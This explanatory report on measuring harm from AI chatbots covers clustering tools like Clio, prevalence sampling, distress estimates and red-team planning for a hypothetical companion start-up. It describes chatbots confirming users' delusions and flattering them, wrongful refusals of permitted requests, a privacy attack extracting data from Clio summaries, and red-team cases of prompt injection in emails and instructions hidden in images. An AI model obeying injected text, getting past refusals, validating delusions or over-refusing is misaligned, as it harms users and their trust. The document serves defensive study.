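Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, offer some evidence of this. They analysed 185 accounts of mental health harm that people had sent to a support group, the Human Line Project. Chatbot users wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote 90. Clinicians coded each account for signs of illness. They found loss of insight, meaning people no longer recognise that they are unwell, in about 60% of the accounts by others but only 22% of the first-hand ones. All four accounts of a death by suicide came from other people.

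The gap may exist because people who have lost insight don't report it, or because relatives write mainly about the most serious cases. The accounts are unverified, and everyone who wrote one already believed that a chatbot had done harm, so Morrin and colleagues treat them as an early warning, not a measure of how common the harm is. Either explanation is still a reason for the companion start-up to let people without an account report a concern about someone else, since they can't use a report button inside the chat.

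User ratings can be misleading. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations in which the AI model Claude might distort a user's view of reality, or take over the user's moral judgements or personal decisions. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for these effects got a thumbs-up more often than average. If the start-up judged its characters by their ratings, it might promote one that agreed with everything a paranoid user told it.

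Analysis of past incidents starts from harm the company already knows about and works backwards. For the nine self-harm coaches, staff would find out who created them, how long they stayed in the gallery and why the filter missed them. They might discover that several creators called starvation "discipline", and add the word to the filter. But the best evidence is probably in users' private conversations with these characters. Ofcom reminds providers that they must consider privacy rights and data protection law when using such data. The start-up would have to decide how many chats it needs to examine and who may read them.

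### Investigating abusive accounts

Investigators can detect some abuse only by comparing accounts. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a group of accounts that all asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules of Anthropic, which makes Claude. Investigators concluded that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and Anthropic removed them. In another case, many accounts used the same complicated prompt to get Claude into sexually explicit role play. A third group was reselling access to Claude.

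Anthropic found all three groups with Clio, its system for summarising conversations in bulk. A few authorised staff then read conversations from the suspicious groups before the company acted. Tamkin and colleagues say that Anthropic does not automatically ban accounts based on Clio's results, because a group can include people who have done nothing wrong.

The start-up might find a similar pattern in its gallery. After moderators remove a character that praises self-starvation, forty new accounts might each post a slightly reworded version. Moderators reviewing the characters one at a time could mistake each for an isolated case. This kind of investigation works best against people who repeat themselves or copy others. It would probably miss one man who uses the chatbot to write threats to one former partner.

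### Asking users, experts and other companies

Logs can show that a user talks to the companion for four hours every night, but someone has to ask to find out whether the user has lost touch with friends or works night shifts and is bored. The Trust & Safety Professional Association advises teams to combine platform data with user research, customer feedback and surveys. Its curriculum also recommends looking at both actual harm and how safe users feel, and comparing languages, regions and groups of users, because the same product can harm people differently. The start-up could interview users who are bereaved, live in its new region or have recently cancelled. However, the users harmed most may be the least willing to talk, and people do not always describe their own habits accurately.

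Outside experts can recognise dangers that staff would overlook. A clinician who treats eating disorders will know current slang for self-starvation, and a charity may hear about a new kind of abuse before any company does. The Human Line Project had 185 usable accounts from people who might never have written to the maker of a chatbot. But experts see only the cases that reach them and seldom have access to a company's data, so they are better at explaining how a harm happens than at judging how common it is on a particular product.

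A company can also learn from its competitors. Through the Tech Coalition's Lantern programme, companies share signals (information about suspected offenders or abuse) so that one company can find an offender another has already identified. Ofcom's list does not name shared signals, but it is not exhaustive. According to Potapov, Lantern has handled more than two million signals and supported more than 350,000 enforcement actions. These totals come from the coalition itself and do not show how many of the actions were justified or how much abuse they prevented.

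Lantern is relevant to the chatbot even though the start-up markets it only to adults. Potapov points out that adults can use generative AI to make sexual material about children or to write grooming messages to send elsewhere. The child may never have used the product and cannot report anything to the company. A warning from the messaging service where the abuse took place might be the start-up's only clue. The start-up should still treat a signal as a reason to investigate, not as proof, since one company's mistake could otherwise lead several others to close an innocent person's accounts.

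### How Clio finds patterns in private chats

No team could read millions of private conversations, and many users would object if it tried. Anthropic built Clio to find patterns in Claude conversations without anyone reading them. It works in five steps:

1. A language model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted Claude to do.
2. The model leaves names and other identifying details out of its answers.
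3. Software turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the answers into clusters. It assigns each answer to the nearest cluster centre, moves every centre to the average of its members, and repeats. Clio drops any cluster that contains too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model looks at a sample from each cluster and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details. A further check removes any cluster whose summary still contains them.
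5. Analysts explore the clusters on a map or in a hierarchy that runs from broad subjects to narrow ones. They can colour the map by other information, such as how often Claude refused a request.

The main advantage is that analysts do not have to know what they are looking for. The companion start-up might find a cluster of users who ask a character how to hide weight loss from their parents. It would then know that its risk profile omits this use and that some of its users are probably children.

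Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they already knew. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is a good result for sorting topics, but it does not show that Clio can recognise harm. Anthropic has since warned researchers not to cite the figure for questions about Claude's behaviour or a user's emotional state, which the 2024 tests did not cover. Those are the questions a companion company would most want to ask. In 2024, a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

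Clio analyzed a million real conversations and found that building web and mobile apps was the largest use of Claude, at just over 10%. It also found thousands of small clusters of conversations, including some in which people asked Claude to interpret their dreams or act as game master for a role-playing game. Conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely than others to be about elder care.

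The safety team found gaps in its own defences by comparing Clio's clusters with the flags from Anthropic's classifiers, which sort content into violating and not violating. The classifiers wrongly flagged people who wanted help with a CV and players who listed the fighting strength of monsters in *Dungeons & Dragons*. They flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of "unconstrained" fictional role play with sensitive themes. A missed flag does not mean that Claude gave a harmful reply, since it may have refused. But a companion chatbot mostly does role play, so the start-up would have good reason to check its own filter for the same weakness.

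### What people use chatbots for

OpenAI published a large study of ChatGPT use in 2025. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes it as an analysis of 1.5 million conversations, but the figures on topics come from a sample of about 1.1 million, dated May 2024 to June 2025. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) took one message from each conversation in this sample. An automated tool removed personal details, and a language model then sorted the messages into 24 categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context. None of the researchers saw the messages.

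Nearly 80% of ChatGPT use fell under practical guidance, seeking information or writing. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Only 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% were games and role play. People were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day by June 2025, so even 1.9% is roughly 50 million a day.

Another estimate from 2025, by Zao-Sanders, ranked therapy and companionship first among uses of generative AI. It drew on posts from sites such as Reddit and Quora, which Chatterji and colleagues think made it unrepresentative. They are probably right, since people are more likely to post about an AI companion than about a corrected email. A trust and safety team that relied on press coverage and online forums could misjudge how people use its own product in the same way.

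The ChatGPT study has different gaps. It leaves out users who said they were under 18, users who had opted out of sharing their messages for training, logged-out users, deleted conversations, and accounts that OpenAI had banned or users had closed. These exclusions protect privacy and matter little for a study of the economy, but they remove many of the people and chats a safety team would most want to know about. A message's topic is also a weak guide to its risk. For example, if a user with an eating disorder asks for low-calorie recipes, the message counts as cooking.

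OpenAI now updates its figures regularly, and its *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages up to September 2026 from people with individual accounts. An earlier release, *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), found that individuals tend to use ChatGPT more often and in more varied ways the longer they have it. If companion users behave similarly, the start-up's profile will become less accurate even if the chatbot and the people using it stay the same.

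Sharma and colleagues come closer to what a safety team needs, because they used Clio's methods to look for harm in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. In 0.076% of the conversations, Claude showed severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for instance by confirming a delusion. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis.

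The rates varied greatly by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for one of the three problems in the study, compared with less than 1% in software development. The start-up needs to study its own chats because the companion chatbot's conversations are nearly all personal, and Claude's overall average would probably make the product look safer than it is.

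Until recently, only the companies could do this sort of research on their own data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a trial in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations through Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. The Stanford team found that in over half of the conversations, people gave Claude work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves.

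### What the summaries miss

Automated summaries are sensitive to how researchers word their questions. If researchers ask Claude what went wrong in each conversation and give it no way to answer "nothing", it will find a fault in every one. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns of this and adds that cluster descriptions tend to "assume the worst", partly because the model's instructions favour clear descriptions of harm. Ordinary agreement with a user can be described as "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic withheld one set of results from the Oxford team because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased question had made them misleading. Such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations, so Anthropic advises against using clusters to measure how common a harm is.

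Rare harms can disappear from the results. If one in 10,000 of the companion's conversations encouraged suicide, a sample of 100,000 would contain about ten. If the system dropped every cluster with fewer than 50 conversations, those ten would be dropped or end up in a larger cluster, perhaps one about sadness. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot find an isolated case of extreme misuse or prove that a behaviour is absent. For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and lets a small number of staff trace results back to accounts.

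Harm that builds up slowly is also difficult to see. A user might come to depend on a companion over hundreds of chats that are each harmless. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), from the Stanford team, notes that its data cannot show how individual conversations develop. Sharma and colleagues could assess whole conversations, but only one at a time, so they could not follow a person from one chat to the next. Among people who gave a length of time in the accounts that Morrin and colleagues collected, the typical person had used a chatbot for a year.

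Even a complete record of a user's chats would not include what happened afterwards. Sharma and colleagues found signs in 0.048% of conversations that a user had adopted a distorted belief and acted on it, which they consider a lower bound. Some users came back and told Claude they regretted sending a message it had written. Others presumably regretted it and never returned, and the people who received the messages were not in the chats to complain. A company can learn about this harm only from people outside the product, such as relatives, charities, the police and other companies.

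### The privacy objection

People tell a companion chatbot things they would not tell a friend, and few expect the company to analyse those conversations. Anthropic says its staff see only general patterns when they use Clio for research. Tamkin and colleagues add that the alternatives are worse, since a company would otherwise have to read private chats or remain ignorant of the harm in them. They admit that some users may still find the system invasive. Anthropic's assurance is weaker for safety investigations, in which staff can identify accounts and read flagged conversations. A company that analyses chats for both research and safety investigations should tell its users that it does.

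A more technical objection is that the summaries might leak private information. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Clio on their own computers, using invented medical conversations. They knew each imaginary patient's age, gender and one symptom. In up to 65% of cases they could extract the patient's medical history from the published summaries, and what they extracted was almost never wrong. The success rate fell as the number of conversations grew. Clio's automated privacy check failed to detect major leaks.

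Anthropic had meanwhile hired specialists at Imperial College London to attack the data from its trial with outside researchers. The specialists could not identify any user in the two weeks they had. Anthropic considers an attack like the one in *CLIOPATRA* possible but far too difficult to be worth the effort, partly because it does not publish the dates of a sample until the study is over. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the outside researchers, and people they know, could learn about a study in advance, and that the specialists' audit did not consider this.

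Neither test is conclusive. The attack used invented patients and a private copy of the system, so it does not show that any real user's secrets have leaked. The audit shows only that one team failed in two weeks. Annamalai and colleagues want formal guarantees, such as differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect the published result. Tamkin and colleagues had found such guarantees hard to apply to a system that writes detailed descriptions, but a rival system, Urania, offers them.

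Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster in future studies. This will make it harder to identify anyone but also hide more of the rare harms. The start-up could avoid part of this trade-off by keeping its summaries internal, because the attack depends on seeing them. Outsiders would then be unable to check what the company says about its users.

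## Which indicators show whether harm is rising or falling?

Clusters from a tool like Clio could show the start-up that some users ask how to hide weight loss, but not whether such conversations have become more common since the spring. To track that change, the start-up needs an indicator that analysts can measure the same way each time, usually prevalence. The Trust & Safety Professional Association calls prevalence measurement "fickle and expensive" but considers a fall in prevalence over time a strong sign that a safety strategy is working.

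### Estimating prevalence from a random sample

Suppose the companion chatbot's users hold 40 million conversations a month. Analysts can estimate how often the chatbot breaks the usage policy in four steps:

1. They draw 10,000 conversations at random, so that every conversation has the same chance of selection. A sample of reported conversations would not work, because users report only some kinds of problem.
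2. Reviewers read each conversation and label it as violating if any of the chatbot's replies broke the policy. They find 12 violations.
3. The analysts divide 12 by 10,000, which gives a prevalence of 0.12%.
4. They extrapolate to the whole month. 0.12% of 40 million is 48,000 conversations.

A second random sample from the same month would probably contain a different number of violations, perhaps 8 or 17. For rare events, the square root of the count is a quick estimate of how much the count varies by chance. The square root of 12 is about 3.5, so any count within twice that, from 5 to 19, would be unsurprising. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 samples. Wilson's method, which works better than the square root for small counts, gives an interval of roughly 0.07% to 0.21%. The monthly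 total could therefore be anywhere from 28,000 to 84,000 conversations.

Three months later, reviewers find 9 violations in a new sample of 10,000. The measured rate has fallen by a quarter, from 0.12% to 0.09%, but the new interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.17% and overlaps most of the old one, so the two samples don't show that harm has fallen. To have a four in five chance of detecting a real fall of this size, the company would need to label about 180,000 conversations each time. At five minutes per conversation, that would take 15,000 hours, compared with about 830 hours for a sample of 10,000.

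A bigger sample does not correct labelling mistakes. If reviewers wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 1,000 as a violation, about 10 of the 12 violations in the first sample would be errors. Meta acknowledges this problem in *Prevalence*, its explanation of its method. It may have two people label the same item, with a third to settle any disagreement.

### Harms too rare for a random sample

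If reviewers find no violations, the rate could still be above zero. When the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random conversations are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. It falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 divided by *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. A clean sample of 10,000 therefore puts the 95% upper limit on the rate at about 0.03%. For the companion chatbot, that is up to 12,000 bad conversations a month.

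Meta publishes only an upper limit for some of the violations it seldom finds in its samples. It warns that this limit may move by a few hundredths of a percentage point between reports without any real change.

The worst harms are often so rare that a random sample can miss them. If a chatbot with 40 million conversations a month encouraged suicide in one of every 100,000, that would be 400 conversations a month, yet a random sample of 10,000 would miss all of them about nine times out of ten. The company can improve its chances of finding them with stratified sampling, dividing the conversations into groups by risk and sampling the riskier groups more heavily.

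In the example below, the start-up's filter marks 2% of conversations as risky. Reviewers read 2,000 of these and 8,000 of the rest.

| Group | Share of all conversations | Sampled | Violations found | Rate in group | Contribution to overall prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as risky | 2% | 2,000 | 100 | 5% | 0.10% |
| All others | 98% | 8,000 | 2 | 0.025% | 0.025% |

The analysts multiply each group's rate by its share of all conversations and add the results, which again gives about 0.12%. Simply dividing the 102 violations by 10,000 would give 1%, about eight times too high. The interval is now narrower, at roughly 0.10% to 0.19%. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the conversations that the filter considered safe, where the analysts found only two violations. Reviewers also have 102 bad conversations to learn from, instead of 12.

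*YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) describes a more elaborate version, in which a classifier scores each video for risk. YouTube sorts views into five groups, four by score and one for videos without a score, and reviewers label a sample from each. Every day, YouTube uses data from the previous 90 days to shift sampling towards the groups where more samples will reduce the error most. Barnett, a statistician at MIT, tried the method on an invented population with a true rate of 0.2% and a sample of 4,000 views. The standard deviation of the estimate was 0.054 percentage points, while a simple random sample of the same size would give about 0.071.

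For the most serious harms, a company may care more about finding cases than estimating a rate. The start-up could review every conversation its filter marks for suicide, or every chat with the nine gallery characters that coached users in self-harm. A targeted search can find people who need help, but its results apply only to the conversations searched. If teenagers adopt a slang term that the filter does not recognise, a search based on the filter will miss conversations that use it every month, which is a good reason to keep sampling the conversations that look safe.

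### Weighting by views

The analysts must decide whether to measure prevalence in the chatbot's public gallery by characters or by views. Suppose the gallery has 200,000 characters and 20 of them praise self-starvation. Prevalence by characters is 0.01%. If gallery characters received 3 million views last month and those 20 received 6,000 of them, prevalence by views is 0.2%, twenty times higher. Removing the 15 least viewed harmful characters would cut the first figure by three quarters but hardly change the second.

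Meta measures prevalence by views for this reason. It divides the estimated views of violating content by the estimated total views, separately for different kinds of violation. YouTube's measure, the violative view rate, covers all violations of its rules except spam. The latest figures in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) are for April to June 2026, while the series in Google's *Transparency Report* runs to the end of 2024.

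| Measure | Earlier value | Later value |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, adult nudity and sexual activity | 0.10–0.11% (Q4 2025) | 0.07–0.08% (Q2 2026) |
| Facebook, violent and graphic content | 0.15–0.16% (Q4 2025) | 0.20–0.21% (Q2 2026) |
| Instagram, violent and graphic content | 0.09–0.10% (Q4 2025) | 0.14–0.15% (Q2 2026) |
| YouTube, all violations except spam | 0.63–0.72% (Q4 2017) | 0.08–0.09% (Q4 2024) |

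The fall in YouTube's rate is far too large to be sampling error, and most of it happened by the end of 2019. But the companies produce all of these figures themselves. Barnett judged YouTube's method statistically sound, but Google paid for the assessment, and Barnett did not have access to the underlying data or examine the quality of the reviewers' decisions. Tiny percentages are also easy to misread. Barnett's conclusion gives the rate as about 0.01%, but a table in the same paper gives 0.18%.

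A measured rate can change for reasons unrelated to the product's safety. Meta attributes the rise in violent content to real-world events. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, YouTube's rate rose slightly in 2025 because the company had tightened its rules on online gambling, so views of some previously permitted content now counted as violations. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes this to better reviewer training and workflows, which changed how reviewers labelled the samples.

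In the same document, Meta announced that it would start using AI to help measure prevalence and that the effect would be visible in its next reports. Those reports included the drop in nudity on Facebook, which Meta credits to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. Meta may be right, but part of the drop could also come from the new way of measuring. The start-up could avoid this ambiguity by keeping some old samples and relabelling them whenever it changed its rules, reviewers or labelling software.

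View-based measures also assume, as Meta states, that the impact of violating content is proportional to how often people see it. But the same content can affect people differently. A character that praises starvation may only bore one visitor but lead another to be hospitalised. Weighting by views also makes no difference to a private chat, which normally has one reader. Meta's measure excludes private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct, the part of its products that most resembles a companion chatbot.

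### Why removals can rise when harm does not

Companies often publish how much content they removed. Google's *Transparency Center* reports that more than 20.7 million YouTube videos were removed in the second half of 2025. A larger number in the next report could mean that people uploaded more bad videos or that YouTube got better at finding them. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* reports that the company's AI systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did. Switching to such a system could double removals even if users' behavior stayed the same.

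YouTube's *Singapore Code of Practice for Online Safety Transparency Report* (2025) similarly warns that figures may change because of new features, outside events or a different number of users. Comparing one report with another therefore may not show whether YouTube's processes have improved.

Removal counts become more useful next to prevalence, because prevalence measures what the company failed to remove in time. If the rules and the labelling stay the same, the two together suggest what has changed:

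| | Prevalence rises | Prevalence falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Removals rise** | More violating content is arriving | The company is catching a larger share of it |
| **Removals fall** | The company is catching a smaller share of it | Less violating content is arriving |

If the start-up's monthly spam removals fell from 4,000 to 2,000 while the prevalence of spam in the gallery also fell, spammers would probably be losing interest. If prevalence rose instead, spammers would probably have found a way past the filter. Successful prevention also tends to reduce removals, as the Trust & Safety Professional Association points out, though nobody can observe how much harm there would have been without it.

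### Speed, mistakes and the users' own view

Many companies report a proactive rate, the share of the violations they acted on that they found before any user reported them. Facebook (2021) reported a rate of over 97% for hate speech but acknowledged that it does not show what the company missed. Suppose the start-up acts on 1,000 violations, 970 of which its filter found first. Its proactive rate is 97%, but if another 9,000 violations went unnoticed, the filter caught fewer than one in ten. In private chats, the rate will be close to 100% almost automatically because hardly anyone reports violations there. The rate can also rise when users stop trusting the report button.

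The Trust & Safety Professional Association measures time to action from detection, so a self-harm coach that stayed in the gallery for six weeks and was removed an hour after the first report would count as one hour. Moderators can also lower the average by handling easy cases first. It helps to record how many people saw the content before its removal. Google now sorts removed YouTube videos into six bands by views, from none to more than 10,000.

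Appeals are a weak guide to moderation mistakes because so few users appeal. YouTube removed 5.9 million videos in the last quarter of 2019, users appealed 1.9% of the removals, and YouTube reversed its decision in 22% of those appeals (Tubefilter, 2020). Google later corrected its reinstatement data for that quarter, so the 22% figure may be off. The error rate among all removals could be much lower, since people who appeal probably have better cases than those who don't, or higher if many wronged users gave up. Matt Koval, then YouTube's liaison with video makers, said that a very high reversal rate would suggest many errors, while a very low one would suggest that YouTube never corrected them.

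A random sample of removals gives a better estimate. Meta now publishes its "enforcement precision", the share of its enforcement actions that were correct, which averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. Roughly one action in eleven or twelve was a mistake. Meta's March 2026 summary includes a more flattering figure from an earlier finding, that the company had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people produced in a quarter. Both figures can be accurate, because the second is a percentage of everything users posted rather than of removals. With 200 billion items, even 0.01% would be 20 million mistakes.

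Surveys can pick up harm that reviewers don't recognise. The Trust & Safety Professional Association suggests asking users whether they saw anything upsetting or harmful, and asking people who have just reported something whether reporting it made them feel safer. Comparing answers by region or age group may reveal a gap in the rules. But people who left the product after a bad experience won't answer, and users who say they are happy may still be coming to harm. Thumbs-up ratings have the same second problem.

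Reports to the authorities cover some of the most serious harms, but the number of reports depends heavily on how hard a company looks. In the last quarter of 2025, Meta sent more than 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house. More than 2 million of these reports concerned shared or re-shared images and videos, so one widely shared picture can produce many reports. At an AI company, testers may also add to the total. Tech Coalition's *Transparency reporting for generative AI* (2026) therefore recommends that companies list material from red-team exercises separately from user activity.

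The last common indicator, the share of product launches that had a risk assessment, measures the company's own conduct. Companies can easily raise it, because a ten-minute form counts as much as a month of research. The Trust & Safety Professional Association suggests also tracking how many recommended safeguards were in the product at launch and how many users adopt the optional ones.

Adoption figures can reflect badly on a company. Snap offers parental controls called Family Center, but plaintiffs suing the company allege that less than 0.33% of its teenage users were enrolled. The evidence for that figure is still sealed, and the court filing doesn't date it. *Measuring Risk II* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compares court records such as this filing with the risk assessments that Snap and YouTube published under EU law. Snap's assessment gives no enrolment figure. An internal Snap document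 described the first goal for Family Center as having a feature to show regulators, parents and the press.

Chapman and Steinberg conclude that both companies have detailed data on user behaviour and experience but don't publish what outsiders would need to judge the safeguards. Internal messages suggest that YouTube never evaluated whether its screen-time reminders help people manage their use, in which case even its staff could not say whether the reminders work.

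### Rates per conversation and per user

A chatbot company can calculate the rate of harm per conversation or per user, and the choice can change the result a great deal. The companion chatbot has 5 million monthly users and an estimated 48,000 violating conversations. If each of these involved a different person, almost 1% of users were affected. If 6,000 people had eight each, only 0.12% were. The rate per conversation is the same in both cases, but in the second a small group of users is in repeated danger, and the company should look for them.

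Rates per message are usually lower still, because a single dangerous reply may appear among two hundred harmless ones. Rates per user depend on the period, since more people will have had at least one bad conversation in a month than in a week. A company should therefore publish the unit and the period with every figure, and say whether it is counting risky situations or bad replies. A user who mentions suicide and gets a careful, helpful answer counts as a risky situation but not as a bad reply.

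### Wrongful refusals

Teams need to measure wrongful refusals as well as violations, because a chatbot that refused every request would have no violations but would be useless. A wrongful refusal happens when the chatbot turns down a request that the usage policy allows, such as a widow asking to talk about her husband's suicide. On a companion product this can harm users, because they may have nobody else to tell.

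Reviewers can measure wrongful refusals with the same random sample they use for prevalence. If the chatbot refused something in 200 of the 10,000 conversations, and reviewers judge that 150 of those refusals were wrong, then 75% of refusals were mistakes and 1.5% of all conversations contained one. At that rate, 600,000 conversations a month would contain a wrongful refusal, compared with 48,000 violations. The two totals are not directly comparable, since most wrongful refusals are an annoyance and some violations could be fatal, but a manager who saw only the violation total would be tempted to keep making the filter stricter.

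Tech Coalition suggests that generative AI companies consider publishing how many prompts their systems rejected. This number has the same weakness as a removal count, because it rises both when more people ask for forbidden things and when the chatbot becomes overcautious. The start-up could also run a fixed set of harmless requests that sound alarming after every update. Because the requests stay the same, any rise in refusals would have to come from the chatbot.

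### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis or of unhealthy attachment. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives them per user and per message:

| Sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
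| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit signs of potential planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The two suicide figures use different definitions, so one cannot be converted into the other. The categories also overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. The article *ChatGPT* on the news site heise online reported the 0.15% as a share of conversations, which would be a different quantity.

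Even a small rate can mean many people when a product is this popular. OpenAI's post doesn't give a total number of users, but The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* applied the rates to roughly 800 million weekly users. It estimated that about 560,000 people a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, with 1.2 million each in the suicide and emotional dependence categories. At the same 0.15% rate, 7,500 of the companion start-up's 5 million users would show signs of suicidal planning. The true number could be much higher because companion chats are mostly personal.

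To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides describing the signs of each problem and what good and bad replies look like, and outside mental health experts reviewed its definitions. It then used automated detection to look for the signs in real conversations. OpenAI says it had to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. It compares this to screening for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

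A hypothetical example shows how much detection errors could matter. Among a million users, 500 (0.05%) show signs of suicidal planning. A detector that catches 90% of them finds 450. If it also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the other users, it adds about 1,000 false alarms. The company would then count 1,450 people, or roughly 0.15%, which is about three times the true rate. OpenAI's post does not include its detector's error rates or explain whether its estimates allow for them. The estimates could also be too low, since some people hide what they are planning. OpenAI calls the figures its best current estimates and says they may change materially as its methods improve.

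None of these rates measures how often ChatGPT responded badly. OpenAI estimated that an update to its GPT-5 model had cut replies that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%, depending on the subject, but its post does not include the underlying failure rates for real conversations. A 65% cut could mean a fall from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%. The post does include scores on sets of more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations. In the set on suicide and self-harm, the updated model met the standard 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous one. OpenAI warns that error rates on such hard cases do not represent ordinary use.

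Clinicians who rated the same replies as desirable or undesirable agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. A start-up that gave this work to a few moderators without clinical training could expect at least as much disagreement, and its measured failure rate might shift noticeably whenever a moderator left.

OpenAI has since turned to harm that develops over a long time. Its *Update on mental health related work* describes new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. It also reports that a court had combined lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health into one proceeding in California. That proceeding may eventually reveal internal measurements, as the cases against Snap and YouTube did.

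OpenAI's 2026 post *ChatGPT recognize context in sensitive conversations* describes giving the model "safety summaries" to help it recognise a risk of self-harm or violence that only becomes clear over time. OpenAI also checked for side effects in everyday chats. It found that replies were broadly comparable with and without the summaries, and that users had no meaningful preference.

If ChatGPT gets better at noticing such risks and OpenAI builds the same improvements into its detector, the measured share of users in distress may rise even if the true share does not. OpenAI cautioned in 2025 that later measurements might not be comparable with its first ones. Comparisons between companies are even harder. Sharma and colleagues counted conversations instead of users and defined the problem differently, so readers cannot use their figures for Claude and OpenAI's for ChatGPT to determine which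 chatbot more people in crisis use.

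## How is a red-team exercise planned and run?

The term "red team" comes from Cold War military exercises, in which one group of officers played the Soviet side and tried to defeat their colleagues' plans. Computer-security specialists borrowed the term for authorised attempts to break into an organisation's systems. Red teams that test generative AI usually attack it through conversation, trying to get a harmful reply.

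Ofcom's 2024 discussion paper divides an exercise into four stages: planning, running the attacks, analysing the results and acting on them. It contrasts red teaming with benchmark tests, which put the same questions to every model. Red teamers can change their approach when something works. If the companion chatbot gives a careless reply to a tester posing as a widow, the tester can try again with a different character or a longer chat.

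### Scoping the exercise from the risk profile

An exercise can be open-ended, to find harms nobody expected, or targeted at harms the company already suspects. The companion start-up has clear targets. One is suicide and self-harm, which its risk profile rates as high. Another is fraud, because the low rating depends on the chatbot refusing to write romance-scam messages, and staff still have to check that it does.

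In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) advise teams to start with the damage that could occur in the real world and work backwards to the attacks that could cause it. They draw on their experience at Microsoft, whose AI red team was formed in 2018 and had run more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. They decide what to test by asking what the system can do and where people will use it. For example, a small model that cannot read encoded text does not need to be tested with encoded instructions. A model could also do far more damage when summarising patient records than when helping someone write short stories.

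Each area of testing should ideally begin with a question or hypothesis about who might harm whom, and how, according to Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*. For example, a tester would know how to check the claim "The chatbot becomes less careful about suicide after 40 messages" and could find it false, whereas "The chatbot is unsafe for vulnerable users" is too vague to test.

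The next step is to write scenarios, and Ofcom found three common kinds. In ordinary use, testers ask innocent questions to see whether the answers are harmful anyway, as they were when Google's AI Overviews showed people the claim that eating rocks can be healthy. In deliberate misuse, testers imitate people such as fraudsters or terrorists. In the third kind, they test the safety filters, for example with misspellings or coded language.

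Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful reply to an innocent user is probably worse than the same reply to someone who worked hard to get it, yet most research on AI safety assumes an attacker. Most people at risk from a companion chatbot will not be attacking it, so the start-up should spend at least half its red-teaming effort on testing ordinary use.

### Microsoft's scheme for describing a threat

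Microsoft's team describes every threat in the same five parts. The table shows the team's email assistant example next to one for the companion chatbot.

| Part | Email assistant | Companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| System | An assistant that summarises a user's emails | The chatbot, a gallery character and the self-harm filter |
| Actor | A scammer | A widow who cannot sleep |
| Tactic | The scammer sends an email that contains hidden instructions for the assistant | None on purpose; she writes about her husband's death for two hours |
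| Weakness | The model struggles to tell its instructions from the text of an email | The filter checks one message at a time and misses the direction of the conversation |
| Impact | The assistant shows a malicious link, and the user loses data or installs malware | The character encourages her despair, and she harms herself |

Microsoft also records the exact steps of the tactic so that someone else can reproduce the attack. Naming the weakness separately from the impact helps the team fix the problem. In the widow's case, a new rule against encouraging suicide would do little if the filter still checked her messages one at a time.

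Simple attacks often work as well as elaborate ones. In one operation, a model that accepts both text and images usually refused illegal requests typed as text but often complied when testers put the instructions in an image. In another, testers got a language model to take part in a scam and connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software, creating an automated scammer that could hold a spoken conversation.

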